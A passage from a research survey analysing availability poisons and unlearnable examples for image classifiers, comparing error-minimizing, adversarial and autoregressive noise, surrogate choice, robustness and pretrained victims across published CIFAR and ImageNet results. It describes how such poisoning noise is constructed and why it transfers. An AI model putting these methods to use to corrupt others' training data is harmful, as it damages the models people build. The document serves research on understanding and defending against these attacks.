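The poisons of Fowl and colleagues contain patterns already found in natural images of another class, so it is unsurprising that networks able to learn from natural images also learn these patterns. Other availability poisons transfer about as widely but use artificial patterns that were not taken from natural images. They therefore test whether models must share natural features for a poison to transfer.

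### Noise that makes the correct label easy to fit

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, reversed the aim of an adversarial example. Instead of looking for a small change that raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label, they looked for one that lowers it:

$$\min_{\hat{w}} \; \sum_i \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \hat{\ell}(y_i, x_i + \delta_i, \hat{w}).$$

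Fowl and colleagues also used a different surrogate, a frozen network trained on clean images. Here the surrogate starts from random weights and trains on the altered images, a few steps at a time, while the attacker keeps adjusting the noise. The process stops when the surrogate makes almost no errors. It can reach that point without learning what a cat looks like, because any pattern that identifies the label is enough.

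Huang and colleagues reason that if the loss is near zero, the victim has nothing left to learn. That is true of the surrogate at the end of the search, but the victim starts from different random weights and can't yet use the noise to predict labels. Its early updates are as large as usual, and they shrink only once it has learned the link between noise and label. The argument therefore assumes that other networks will also learn the noise more easily than the images, which is what a theory of transfer has to explain.

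These poisons do transfer in practice. When noise was computed separately for each CIFAR-10 image using a ResNet-18 surrogate, four architectures trained on the poisoned images reached 18.9% to 29.0% accuracy, compared with over 91% after clean training. When all images of a class shared a single pattern, accuracy was 13.5% to 16.9%. Shared patterns computed on ImageNet reduced the accuracy of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. However, Huang and colleagues had matched each CIFAR-10 class to the ImageNet class that looked most similar, so the resemblance between classes may have helped the patterns transfer.

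Tao and colleagues' Gaussian example shows why these poisons are hard to explain by natural features. Suppose the attacker shifts the 30,000 weak features *towards* the label, so that their average goes from $\eta y$ to $3\eta y$. A classifier trained on the altered data relies on these features more heavily, but it still classifies 97.1% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 97.7% after clean training. Strengthening natural features does little harm because they still point to the correct label.

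Suppose the attacker leaves the natural features alone and instead applies the same shift to 30,000 features that have no relation to the label in clean data. The classifier learns to use them, but on clean inputs they add only noise, which lowers its accuracy to 84.1%. More such features would bring accuracy closer to the 50% expected from guessing, but never below it. Reversing the natural features' relation to the label had reduced the same learner's accuracy to 15.9%.

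So artificial patterns should reduce a victim model's accuracy to about chance, while features borrowed from the wrong class should make the model systematically wrong. The results roughly agree. Fowl and colleagues' best poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to below the 10% expected from random guessing, while the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' victim models stayed above 10%.

The victim model's errors also support this explanation. When Huang and colleagues altered only the training images of birds, the model assigned clean birds to other classes but did not classify other images as birds. No clean image, whether of a bird or anything else, contains the pattern that marked birds during training.

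### Noise made without a surrogate

If any easily learned pattern will do, the attacker may not need a surrogate at all. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first separated the noise in existing poisons from the images, gave each piece of noise its image's label, and fitted a linear classifier. It correctly classified 100% of both the error-minimizing noise and the class-targeted adversarial noise, and 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial noise. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

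They then made noise of this kind directly. They gave each class its own cluster of random points, far enough from the others for a flat boundary to separate them, and turned each coordinate into a uniform patch of the image. The procedure takes seconds and does not use the images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 victims reached between 10.6% and 14.9% accuracy, and VGG-11 reached 28.3%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of all four fell from about 80% to between 10.7% and 14.7%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this idea, using only linear classifiers as surrogates.

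*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses a different kind of pattern, autoregressive noise, in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours, with different weights for each class. For example, a one-dimensional rule might set each value to the average of the previous two. Starting from 2 and 6 gives 4, 5 and 4.5, while starting from $-1$ and 3 gives 1, 2 and 1.5. The two sequences look unrelated, but a filter that averages two consecutive values and subtracts the next returns zero everywhere on both. The same filter generally gives nonzero values on noise made with another class's weights.

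Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, so they are well suited to detecting this noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer network by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly. They then tested the noise on seven architectures, along with five other poisons scaled to the same Euclidean size. The table shows percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for autoregressive noise and three of the other poisons. The "random" poison adds one random pattern to every image of a class.

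| Victim | Adversarial | Error-minimizing | Random | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.8 | 26.9 | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| VGG-19 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 82.0 | 12.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 15.3 | 32.2 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| MobileNet | 15.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 | 15.2 |
| EfficientNet | 16.2 | 23.9 | 86.9 | 13.5 |
| DenseNet | 18.0 | 28.2 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| Vision transformer | 41.7 | 41.0 | 74.5 | 19.7 |

The first two poisons were made with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The autoregressive noise was made without a surrogate, and it transfers better than either of them to every victim. The same ten rules also worked on photographs of house numbers (6.8%) and on STL-10, another set of object photographs (11.7%). House numbers and CIFAR-10 have no classes in common, so the shared pattern can't have come from natural features of those classes.

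The alignment explanation doesn't apply to these results because there is no surrogate gradient, whether input gradient or poisoning gradient, for the victim's gradient to align with. The complexity explanation doesn't apply either, because there is no surrogate to simplify. The victims' poisoning gradients may still resemble one another, but what the victims learn easily would have to explain that resemblance. *SoK* (2026), a survey, also explains these gradient-free poisons by the correlations that models tend to capture. The attacker does still build in some knowledge of the victims, and the hand-set network partly serves as a surrogate. But the noise also harmed the vision transformer, which isn't built around sliding filters, and this surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

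### Which patterns victims learn

Yu and colleagues conclude that linearly separable noise is enough for an availability poison to work, and that existing poisons succeed by giving the victim this shortcut. Their own experiments show that this needs qualifying, because the victim must also be able to pick out the pattern during its own kind of training. When they gave every pixel its own value instead of using uniform patches, the noise was just as separable, but victims trained with random crops and flips kept high accuracy. The random poison in the table is also separable, since all images of a class carry the same pattern, yet VGG-19 and EfficientNet still reached more than 80% accuracy.

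Linear separability isn't necessary either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear test in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* and found that the classifier fitted only 39.58% of autoregressive noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images. This is consistent with how the noise is generated. Its random starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, so each class's noise averages to zero and no single direction marks the class. The sign doesn't affect a filter that checks for a zero response.

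A victim also never sees the noise by itself. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that a linear network can fit certain poisoned datasets, images included. But when Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested this in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), the results varied widely. A linear classifier fitted 99.4% of the images with error-minimizing noise, but only 57.0% of those with adversarial noise and 48.1% of those with autoregressive noise, compared with 48.0% of clean images. Adversarial and autoregressive noise, two of the strongest poisons, therefore make the images little or no easier for a linear classifier to fit.

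Their tests on simpler victims show that a poison's effect depends heavily on the learner. A three-layer fully connected network reached 62.1% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 data and 62.0% when trained on data with autoregressive noise, so the noise had almost no effect. It had a small effect on LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, which fell from 80.7% to 73.3%. Adversarial poisons also had little effect on the fully connected network (61.0%), whereas error-minimizing noise reduced its accuracy to 28.5%. Evidently, not all learners use the fragile features that a ResNet-18 uses, whether natural or artificial.

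Zhu and colleagues also argue against linear shortcuts because linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still reach over 30% accuracy on clean images, compared with 39% after clean training. If the shortcut were linear, we would expect linear models to lose the most accuracy. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the victim models were trained with random crops and flips, while the separability tests used neither. Crops and flips move the pattern around, which makes it harder for a linear classifier to detect than for a convolutional network.

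Removing the linear pattern is a more direct test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) proposed training a linear classifier on the poisoned images, then deleting the directions it uses from every image. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy on error-minimizing data from 24.2% to 71.7%, so linear patterns probably cause much of the damage there. But it raised accuracy only from 14.8% to 23.7% for a more robust variant whose noise is 96.7% separable, so something else in that noise also misleads the victim model. It also restored accuracy to 84.7% for autoregressive noise, even though no linear classifier fits that noise well. The deletion may disturb other patterns too, so it is only a rough way to tell causes apart.

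The spatial scale of the noise also matters. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) blurred poisoned images to remove fine detail, and several existing poisons, including Yu and colleagues' patches, lost most of their effect. They infer that victims mainly learn the fine detail of the noise, which is a little surprising for uniform patches, whose finest detail is the edges between them. This inference applies to the existing poisons and is not a limit on what networks can learn, because Cai and colleagues also made noise that remained effective after filtering by spreading it over coarse and fine scales.

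### What victims learn from the images

If networks learned only the shortcut, their internal features should be useless for natural images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining only the last layer of a poisoned ResNet-18 on 5,000 clean images. They repeated this with the network from each epoch of poisoned training and kept the best result. A network with random weights reached 36.0% accuracy. Networks trained on adversarial poisons reached 70.0%, compared with 58.7% for autoregressive noise, 43.3% for Yu and colleagues' noise and 39.6% for error-minimizing noise.

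Some poisoned networks therefore learn useful features but don't use them. The figures are still well below the 82.30% that Fowl and colleagues obtained by training a whole network on the same number of clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the poisoned features are at best a partial substitute for features learned from clean data.

How the features develop during training is more informative. Features learned from adversarial poisons kept improving throughout training, even as accuracy on clean images fell below chance, while those learned from autoregressive noise were useful only in early epochs and then deteriorated. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that adversarial noise consists of features that networks use to classify images, so correcting the last layer can make those features useful on clean images, whereas no correction can make synthetic noise informative about them. On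 this account, the two kinds of poison can produce similar accuracy by different mechanisms.

### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues look for a single quantity behind all these poisons. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They apply it to the features $Z$ that a victim computes from a clean image and the features $Z'$ it computes from the poisoned version, and claim that effective poisons work by reducing it. Their main theorem bounds the victim's expected error on clean data:

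$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{poisoned}} - 4I(Z, Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2} d(Z, Z').$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty of the labels and $d$ measures how far apart the two feature distributions are. Lower mutual information raises the upper bound on the error, but that doesn't force the error itself to rise. The proof also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The bound may be too loose to matter. For ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, so the bound on the error rate is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless the mutual information exceeds 2. Zhu and colleagues measure values between 0.50 and 0.71, but these are averages over one-dimensional projections of the features and can't be used directly in the formula.

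A further theorem links mutual information to the spread of poisoned features within each class, and Zhu and colleagues use it to justify a new poison that makes features of the same class more alike. This link is also loose. Halving every feature's distance from its class average reduces the spread but leaves mutual information unchanged, because the halving is reversible. Another term in the theorem, the entropy of $Z'$ given $Z$, should account for this, but Zhu and colleagues treat it as a constant. The theorem also adds this term, whereas the proof subtracts it.

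The measurements are better support than the theorems. Across poisons, the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the reduction in mutual information, 0.03 with the separability of the noise, and 0.28 with the separability of the poisoned images. However, only the first correlation includes harmless random noise. Recalculating it from the paper's table without the random noise gives 0.70. Also leaving out the paper's own poison, which was designed to reduce mutual information, gives 0.57 for the remaining eight. A correlation of that size among eight points could easily be chance. Most of the poisons are also more than 90% separable, so their ranking by separability depends on small differences.

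Interventions provide stronger evidence. Adding a penalty on mutual information to the search for error-minimizing noise lowered the victim's accuracy from 24.2% to 15.6%. A new poison from the same study reduced the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 victims to between 9.9% and 17.8%, including the fully connected networks that autoregressive noise had failed to affect. This poison transfers impressively, but its noise is also 99.9% linearly separable, so an easily learned pattern could explain its success equally well.

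A more basic problem is that mutual information describes the features of a victim that has already trained on the poison, so it doesn't explain why noise made with one network, or with none, should have the same effect on another.

The comparison on CIFAR-100 shows how widely the effect spreads. The figures are again clean accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 1%.

| Victim | Clean training | Error-minimizing | Adversarial | Autoregressive |
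|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.65 | 2.09 | 3.73 | 6.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.25 | 2.14 | 4.51 | 9.05 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.78 | 2.69 | 3.90 | 5.26 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.46 | 2.45 | 3.16 | 5.21 |
| Vision transformer | 66.54 | 4.25 | 3.23 | 24.10 |

The error-minimizing and adversarial poisons were made using a ResNet-18, but they don't consistently harm ResNet-18 victims more than other architectures. Compared with these poisons, noise made without a surrogate transfers nearly as well among the convolutional networks and clearly worse to the transformer, the reverse of the earlier CIFAR-10 result. The ranking of the poisons isn't reliable. In the 2022 experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing noise reached 74.58% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Zhu and colleagues report 2.09%. The 2022 experiments limited the noise by its Euclidean size, which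 required changing the search for the noise, and this may explain the difference.

### Whether an artificial pattern is a non-robust feature

A defender of the shared-feature explanation can reply that these patterns are non-robust features. Autoregressive noise meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition on the poisoned training set, because it predicts the label there and a change as small as the noise itself can remove it. The reply is correct if the definition can apply to any data distribution, not only the natural one.

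But the natural distribution explained why the surrogate and the victim rely on the same patterns. With artificial noise, the victims share the pattern only because the attacker put it in their training data. That explains why they all encounter the pattern, but not why they all learn it.

Victim models don't all learn the pattern, and the wider definition doesn't predict which ones will. How well a pattern predicts the label depends only on the data, so it is the same for every victim. Yet the random patterns left DenseNet at chance accuracy and VGG-19 at 82%, and autoregressive noise severely reduced the accuracy of ResNets without affecting fully connected networks. The rest of the data matters too. When Zhu and colleagues added autoregressive noise to just one class of CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class fell to 0.7%. When they added it to one class of CIFAR-100, accuracy on that class was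 90%, compared with 88% after clean training, although the noise marked its class just as reliably. Any explanation of these differences has to include the learner and its training.

The wider definition also loses the original's best prediction. When a poison uses features borrowed from cats, we can predict that the victim will misclassify clean cats, and as what. We can predict less from a pattern that occurs in no clean image, only that the victim will lack something it relied on. The distinction also matters in practice. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that existing unlearnable examples lose their effect on pretrained victims, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) attributes this mainly to the mismatch between the noise and the statistics of natural images.

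## Experiments that change the surrogate's capacity and robustness

Poisoning noise made without a surrogate can still transfer widely, but it can't be used to test the complexity explanation's claim about which kind of surrogate an attacker should prefer. Testing that claim requires changing only the surrogate while keeping the attack and the victims the same. Fowl and colleagues did this with their adversarial poisons, using surrogates of several designs and one trained to resist adversarial examples.

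### Surrogates of different sizes

The table gives each victim's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on untargeted poisons from each surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
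| Small convolutional network | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| VGG-19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |

The ranking of the surrogates does not follow their capacity. VGG-19, a large network, is the worst surrogate against four of the five victims, but the next worst is MobileNetV2, which is small enough for phones. The small convolutional network and the much larger ResNet-50 are almost tied, with averages of 11.1% and 11.3% over the five victims. ResNet-18 makes stronger poison than the larger ResNet-50 against every victim, which gives the complexity explanation some support. But by the same reasoning, the small convolutional network should make stronger poison than ResNet-18, and it does not do so against any victim.

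Small differences in the table may come from where the attacker's search started, which affects the strength of an untargeted poison. Fowl and colleagues don't report how accurate each surrogate was or how often the attack fooled it, so a surrogate that produced weak poisons may simply have been inaccurate or hard to attack.

Using the victim's own architecture as the surrogate doesn't help much either. Three of the other four surrogates harmed VGG-19 more than a VGG-19 surrogate did, and the same is true for MobileNetV2. There is weak evidence that matching helps, since VGG-19 is the most resistant victim under each of the other four surrogates but only the third most resistant under its own. Matching mattered much more in Demontis and colleagues' experiments with SVMs.

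A far simpler surrogate can also work if the attacker changes the objective. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* trains a linear classifier on clean images, freezes it, and looks for noise that the classifier assigns to the image's own class. A second aim, given a ninth of the weight, is for the classifier to rate every class equally likely when the noise is subtracted from the image. The subtracted images are the poisons. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the accuracy of five victim models to between 12.77% and 20.32%. A ResNet-18 reached 12.77% accuracy with these poisons, compared with 24.82% under the same training with error-minimizing noise, which requires a deep surrogate. So an attacker can do without a high-capacity surrogate. But this noise is an artificial pattern designed to be easy for a linear model to classify, so its success is weak evidence about how much capacity a surrogate needs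 to find natural fragile features.

### A robust surrogate makes weak poisons

How the surrogate was trained mattered far more than its size. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 81.79%, and the other four victims reached between 77.70% and 85.58%. Random noise of the same size had left the ResNet-18 victim at 90.52%, so these poisons did only somewhat more harm than noise. The change in training moved the victim's accuracy by 76 points, compared with a difference of 12 points between the best and worst architectures.

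This result counts against the rule that smoother surrogates make better attacks, because adversarial training smooths a network's loss considerably. The shared-feature explanation predicts the result, because a robust model relies less on fragile features. Perturbing an image to mislead that model therefore adds few of the patterns that an ordinary victim would learn. Fowl and colleagues explain the failure this way.

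Ilyas and colleagues' control experiment with a robust model had already suggested the same outcome. Networks trained on its relabelled images mostly learned the shifted labels, so training on the same images with the correct labels would produce networks that classify most clean images correctly.

However, the result doesn't distinguish between shared features and aligned gradients as explanations. Robust and ordinary networks also have poorly aligned input gradients, so an attacker who chose a surrogate by gradient alignment would have avoided the robust one too.

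The poisons might also have failed simply because robust models are hard to attack. After the search, the surrogate may still have put many images in their original class. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 82.17% of clean CIFAR-10 images and still got 50.35% right after 100 steps of PGD. An image that the attack fails to push into another class probably contains little of that class's pattern. The simple SVMs of Demontis and colleagues may have been poor surrogates for a similar reason.

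### Why slight robustness helps evasion

In evasion, by contrast, attacks transfer better when the surrogate has had a little adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates against perturbations of different maximum sizes, here called the training radius $r$. As $r$ grew, the success rate of transferred attacks first rose and then fell, which they explain as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity.

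The gain in smoothness follows from the training objective. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within distance $r$ of each image, which is the ordinary loss plus the amount by which an attack can raise it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \ell(y, x+\delta, w) = \ell(y, x, w) + \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \ell(y, x+\delta, w) - \ell(y, x, w)\right].$$

Suppose the training image is a local minimum of the loss, so the input gradient there is zero. The term in brackets is then approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma r^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any input direction. Minimizing the total therefore penalizes curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the radius $r$. With a curvature of 10, the penalty is 0.05 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.45 at a radius of 0.3. On a smoother surrogate, the gradient changes less along the attack's path, so it stays useful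 farther along that path.

But adversarial training also makes the surrogate's input gradients less like the victim's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a robust surrogate trains on perturbed images and the victim on natural ones, and a larger perturbation radius moves the two distributions further apart. Their measurements fit this trade-off. As the radius grew, smoothness improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling.

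Label smoothing, a training method that gives the wrong classes a small share of each label, shows that making a surrogate smoother isn't enough to improve transfer when gradient similarity falls. It made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but reduced their gradient similarity considerably, and attacks from them always transferred worse than attacks from ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (8 steps on the 255-step colour scale), success against a ResNet-50 fell from 79.9% to 47.5%.

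The benefit of adversarial training also depended on the attack budget. On ImageNette, it raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 61.7% to 96.5% at a budget of 16/255, but only from 11.2% to 14.7% at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3% but lowered it against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%. The best training radius differed between datasets and between attack budgets.

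### Larger studies of evasion disagree

Two studies from late 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether attacks from robust surrogates transfer better to ordinary victims. *Defense That Attacks* paired four small surrogate architectures with eight larger victims on ImageNet and trained an ordinary and a robust version of each. Ordinary victims averaged 32.88% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 26.58% under attacks from robust ones. The difference was much larger for robust victims, which averaged 48.09% and 13.16% respectively.

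The advantage against ordinary victims was modest but fairly consistent, appearing in 27 of the 32 surrogate-victim pairs. Most of the exceptions were pairs of related architectures. For example, attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 left an ordinary DenseNet-201 at 8.45%, while those from a robust DenseNet-121 left it at 11.95%. Ordinary models with related architectures apparently have enough in common that training the surrogate robustly no longer helps.

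In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 models. Their surrogates included the least robust, the median and the most robust of a large collection of published defences. On CIFAR-10, attacks made with ordinary surrogates reduced ordinary victims' accuracy to 22.6% on average, while attacks made with the three robust surrogates left it between 72% and 79%. On ImageNet, the figures were 42.6% and between 68% and 70%. On average, robust surrogates did better only against robust victims, whose accuracy they lowered by 1.7 to 6.5 points more than ordinary surrogates did. The largest gain for a single attack was nearly 14 points. Zhang and colleagues had found that the gradients of adversarially trained models align well with those of models trained to have small input gradients, which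 may be why attacks transfer better between robust models.

Among models that were already robust, using a more robust surrogate did not reliably make attacks transfer better. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used it to attack the other defended models. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its attacks' success was between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for all nine attacks. With ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily be chance, so the experiment rules out only a strong linear relation. It doesn't contradict the rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found, because such a curve can have a correlation near zero and the ten surrogates included no ordinary models.

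One of the nine attacks, LGV, trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before computing any perturbations. With the median defended surrogate, it left ordinary CIFAR-10 victims at 8% accuracy, while the other eight attacks left them at 81% on average. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness. If so, the surrogate's architecture didn't cause the other attacks' poor transfer, and ordinary training is enough to restore whatever transfer depends on.

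### Attack size and training radius

The disagreement may come largely from differences in attack size relative to the radius used in training. *Defense That Attacks* trained its robust models at a radius of 2/255 and attacked them with a budget of 16/255, eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public benchmark, and attacked with its budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Those models had to withstand perturbations of about the size the attacker used.

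The example with two coordinates from the account of fragile features shows why this ratio should matter. A coordinate equal to $my$, where $y$ is the label and $m$ is positive, still predicts the label after a shift of up to $r$ only if $m$ is greater than $r$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can reverse the coordinate only if $m$ is less than $\varepsilon$. If robust training makes the surrogate ignore every coordinate that fails at radius $r$, an attack on it can exploit only those with

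$$r < m < \varepsilon.$$

This range is wide when the radius is 2/255 and the budget is 16/255, and empty when the radius equals the budget. Real networks do not ignore fragile features so completely, but the tendency should be similar. The range doesn't explain why a robust surrogate can do better than an ordinary one when the budget is large, though smoothness may help explain it.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial poisons. Fowl and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 but do not state the radius at which they trained their robust surrogate. If it was also about 8/255, the surrogate had few features left for the attack to exploit, and evasion attacks computed on it would probably have failed too, as they did for Fenaux and colleagues at the same budget. The degree of robustness, more than any difference between poisoning and evasion, may therefore explain why a robust surrogate ruins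 poisons while a slightly robust one improves evasion. Either way, the failure of poisons computed on a robust surrogate counts against a general preference for smoother surrogates.

For error-minimizing noise, which lowers the surrogate's loss instead of raising it, a similar limit follows directly from the mathematics. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, wanted poisons that would survive adversarial training by the victim, so they computed the noise on a surrogate that was itself undergoing adversarial training. For each image the attacker picks noise $u$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ to lower the surrogate's loss, after which an adversary adds a perturbation $a$ of size at most $r$ to raise it. If $\varepsilon \le r$, the adversary can always choose $a = -u$ and cancel the noise, so

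$$\min_{\|u\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{\|a\| \le r} \; \hat{\ell}(y, x + u + a, \hat{w}) \ge \hat{\ell}(y, x, \hat{w}).$$

The noise then can't bring the worst-case loss below the surrogate's loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the attacker's budget should exceed the training radius.

Robust surrogates can make strong error-minimizing noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 23.24% accuracy with Fu and colleagues' noise, which came from a robust surrogate, and 24.82% with error-minimizing noise from an ordinary surrogate. Switching to a robust surrogate therefore hardly changed the strength of error-minimizing noise, although it nearly eliminated the effect of adversarial poisons. The shared-feature explanation accounts for this difference. Adversarial poisons depend on the natural fragile patterns that the surrogate has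 learned, and a robust surrogate has learned few. Error-minimizing noise creates its own pattern, which a robust surrogate can also learn if the pattern is large enough to survive robust training. The comparison isn't exact, because Fu and colleagues also designed their noise to withstand random changes to the images, and the two robust surrogates may have had different training radii.

Fu and colleagues' noise also weakened adversarially trained victims, which adversarial poisons from ordinary surrogates barely affected. Tao and colleagues measured the accuracy of such victims under AutoAttack, a strong combination of evasion attacks. It was 46.99% after training on clean data, 46.13% after training on Fowl and colleagues' poisons and 33.09% after training on Fu and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues' poisons reduced the victim's robustness but not its accuracy on unperturbed images, which was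 higher than with clean data (85.63% against 82.17%). As in evasion, a robust surrogate worked better against a robust victim, although the two poisons also had different objectives.

Fowl and colleagues used only one robust surrogate, so their results can't show whether slight robustness helps adversarial poisons. Testing this would require repeating their attack with surrogates trained at several radii below the poison's budget. As the radius grows, the victim's accuracy should fall at first and rise later if smoothness helps poisons as it helps evasion attacks, but should rise from the start if only the supply of fragile features matters.

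## Experiments that change the victim's starting weights or learning objective

Comparing surrogates can't isolate the victim's effect, because each surrogate produces a different poison. Isolating it requires giving the same poison to victims that learn in different ways. Two studies from 2026 do this with networks pretrained on other images. An older study of fragile features changes the network's learning objective.

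### Pretrained victims

Practitioners usually take a network pretrained on a large dataset and train it further on their own data, called fine-tuning, rather than start from random weights. *When Priors Backfire* tested whether unlearnable examples, whose added noise severely reduces the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, also work on pretrained networks.

An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images. When fine-tuned on poisoned images instead, it still reached 61.82% with Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise (EMN), 74.46% with Fu and colleagues' robust version (REM) and 82.72% with a related method, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE). The same architecture trained from random starting weights reached only 16.42% with EMN, 15.18% with REM and 10.67% with TUE.

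The source of the pretrained weights also mattered. The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on each poison, and the columns show the source of the victim's starting weights. LSP is Yu and colleagues' noise made of uniform patches, GUE is a method based on game theory, and BAIT is the poison the paper proposes.

| Poison | Random | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
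|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 16.42 | 28.33 | 48.58 | 61.82 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 49.00 | 82.26 | 82.72 |
| REM | 15.18 | 37.91 | 60.88 | 74.46 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 38.53 | 60.64 | 54.20 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 15.55 | 27.05 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 9.75 | 20.58 | 14.40 |

Pretraining on house numbers protected the victim somewhat against the five older poisons, and pretraining on varied photographs protected it more. The poison may not explain all of that difference, because a network pretrained on house numbers might also do worse than one pretrained on photographs after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10.

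Experiments with artificial patterns had already shown that different architectures can learn different things from the same poisoned images. Here both the images and the architecture are the same, so a theory based only on those two can't explain the difference.

### How starting weights can decide what a network learns

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's early layers turn each training image into two numbers, one of size $a$ that reflects the natural content and one of size $b$ that reflects the added noise. Both match the label perfectly. The last layer starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent on the squared error to give the correct label a score of 1. The natural content ends up supplying this share of the score:

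$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

In a randomly initialized network with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the natural content supplies 0.1 of the score and the noise supplies 0.9. If pretraining raises $a$ to 6, the natural content supplies 0.8. Both networks fit the training data exactly, but on clean images, which contain no noise, the first network's score falls to 0.1 and the second's only to 0.8. Pretraining could also protect the victim by making it less sensitive to the noise. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the natural content again supplies 0.8 of the score.

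In a real network, training also changes the early layers. With a low learning rate, the victim's pretrained features stay mostly intact, but with a high one, training may reshape them to fit the noise. The learning rate could therefore change the outcome even when the starting weights are the same.

*When Priors Backfire* tested the role of the pretrained weights by progressively replacing the ImageNet network's layers with randomly initialized ones, until no pretrained layers remained. Accuracy after training on the poisons fell steadily as more layers were replaced, so pretraining's protection is a matter of degree. This is what the example would suggest, since each replacement removes some of the network's existing sensitivity to natural content.

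The study also measured how far the parameters travelled. If $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the parameters during epoch $i$, the distance after $t$ epochs is

$$v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \|\Delta\theta_i\|_2.$$

When trained on images with error-minimizing noise, a randomly initialized network's weights moved little. A pretrained network's weights moved about as far as they did on clean data, and its accuracy on clean test images rose along with its training accuracy. The likely reason is that the noise soon lets the randomly initialized network fit the labels, which leaves small gradients, while the pretrained network keeps learning from the images. The rising test accuracy supports this explanation better than the distance moved, which can't establish it alone because it includes back-and-forth movement and doesn't measure what a network learned.

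### Whether the learning rate explains the difference

The pretrained victims used a learning rate of 0.001, but the paper gives no rate for the randomly initialized ones. If those used a much higher rate, as is common, the main comparison changed both the starting weights and the learning rate. The pretrained network reached 84.10% on clean data, about ten points below Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained from scratch, which also suggests fairly gentle fine-tuning. The layer-replacement test would separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the learning rate if every network in it used the same rate, but the paper doesn't state this either.

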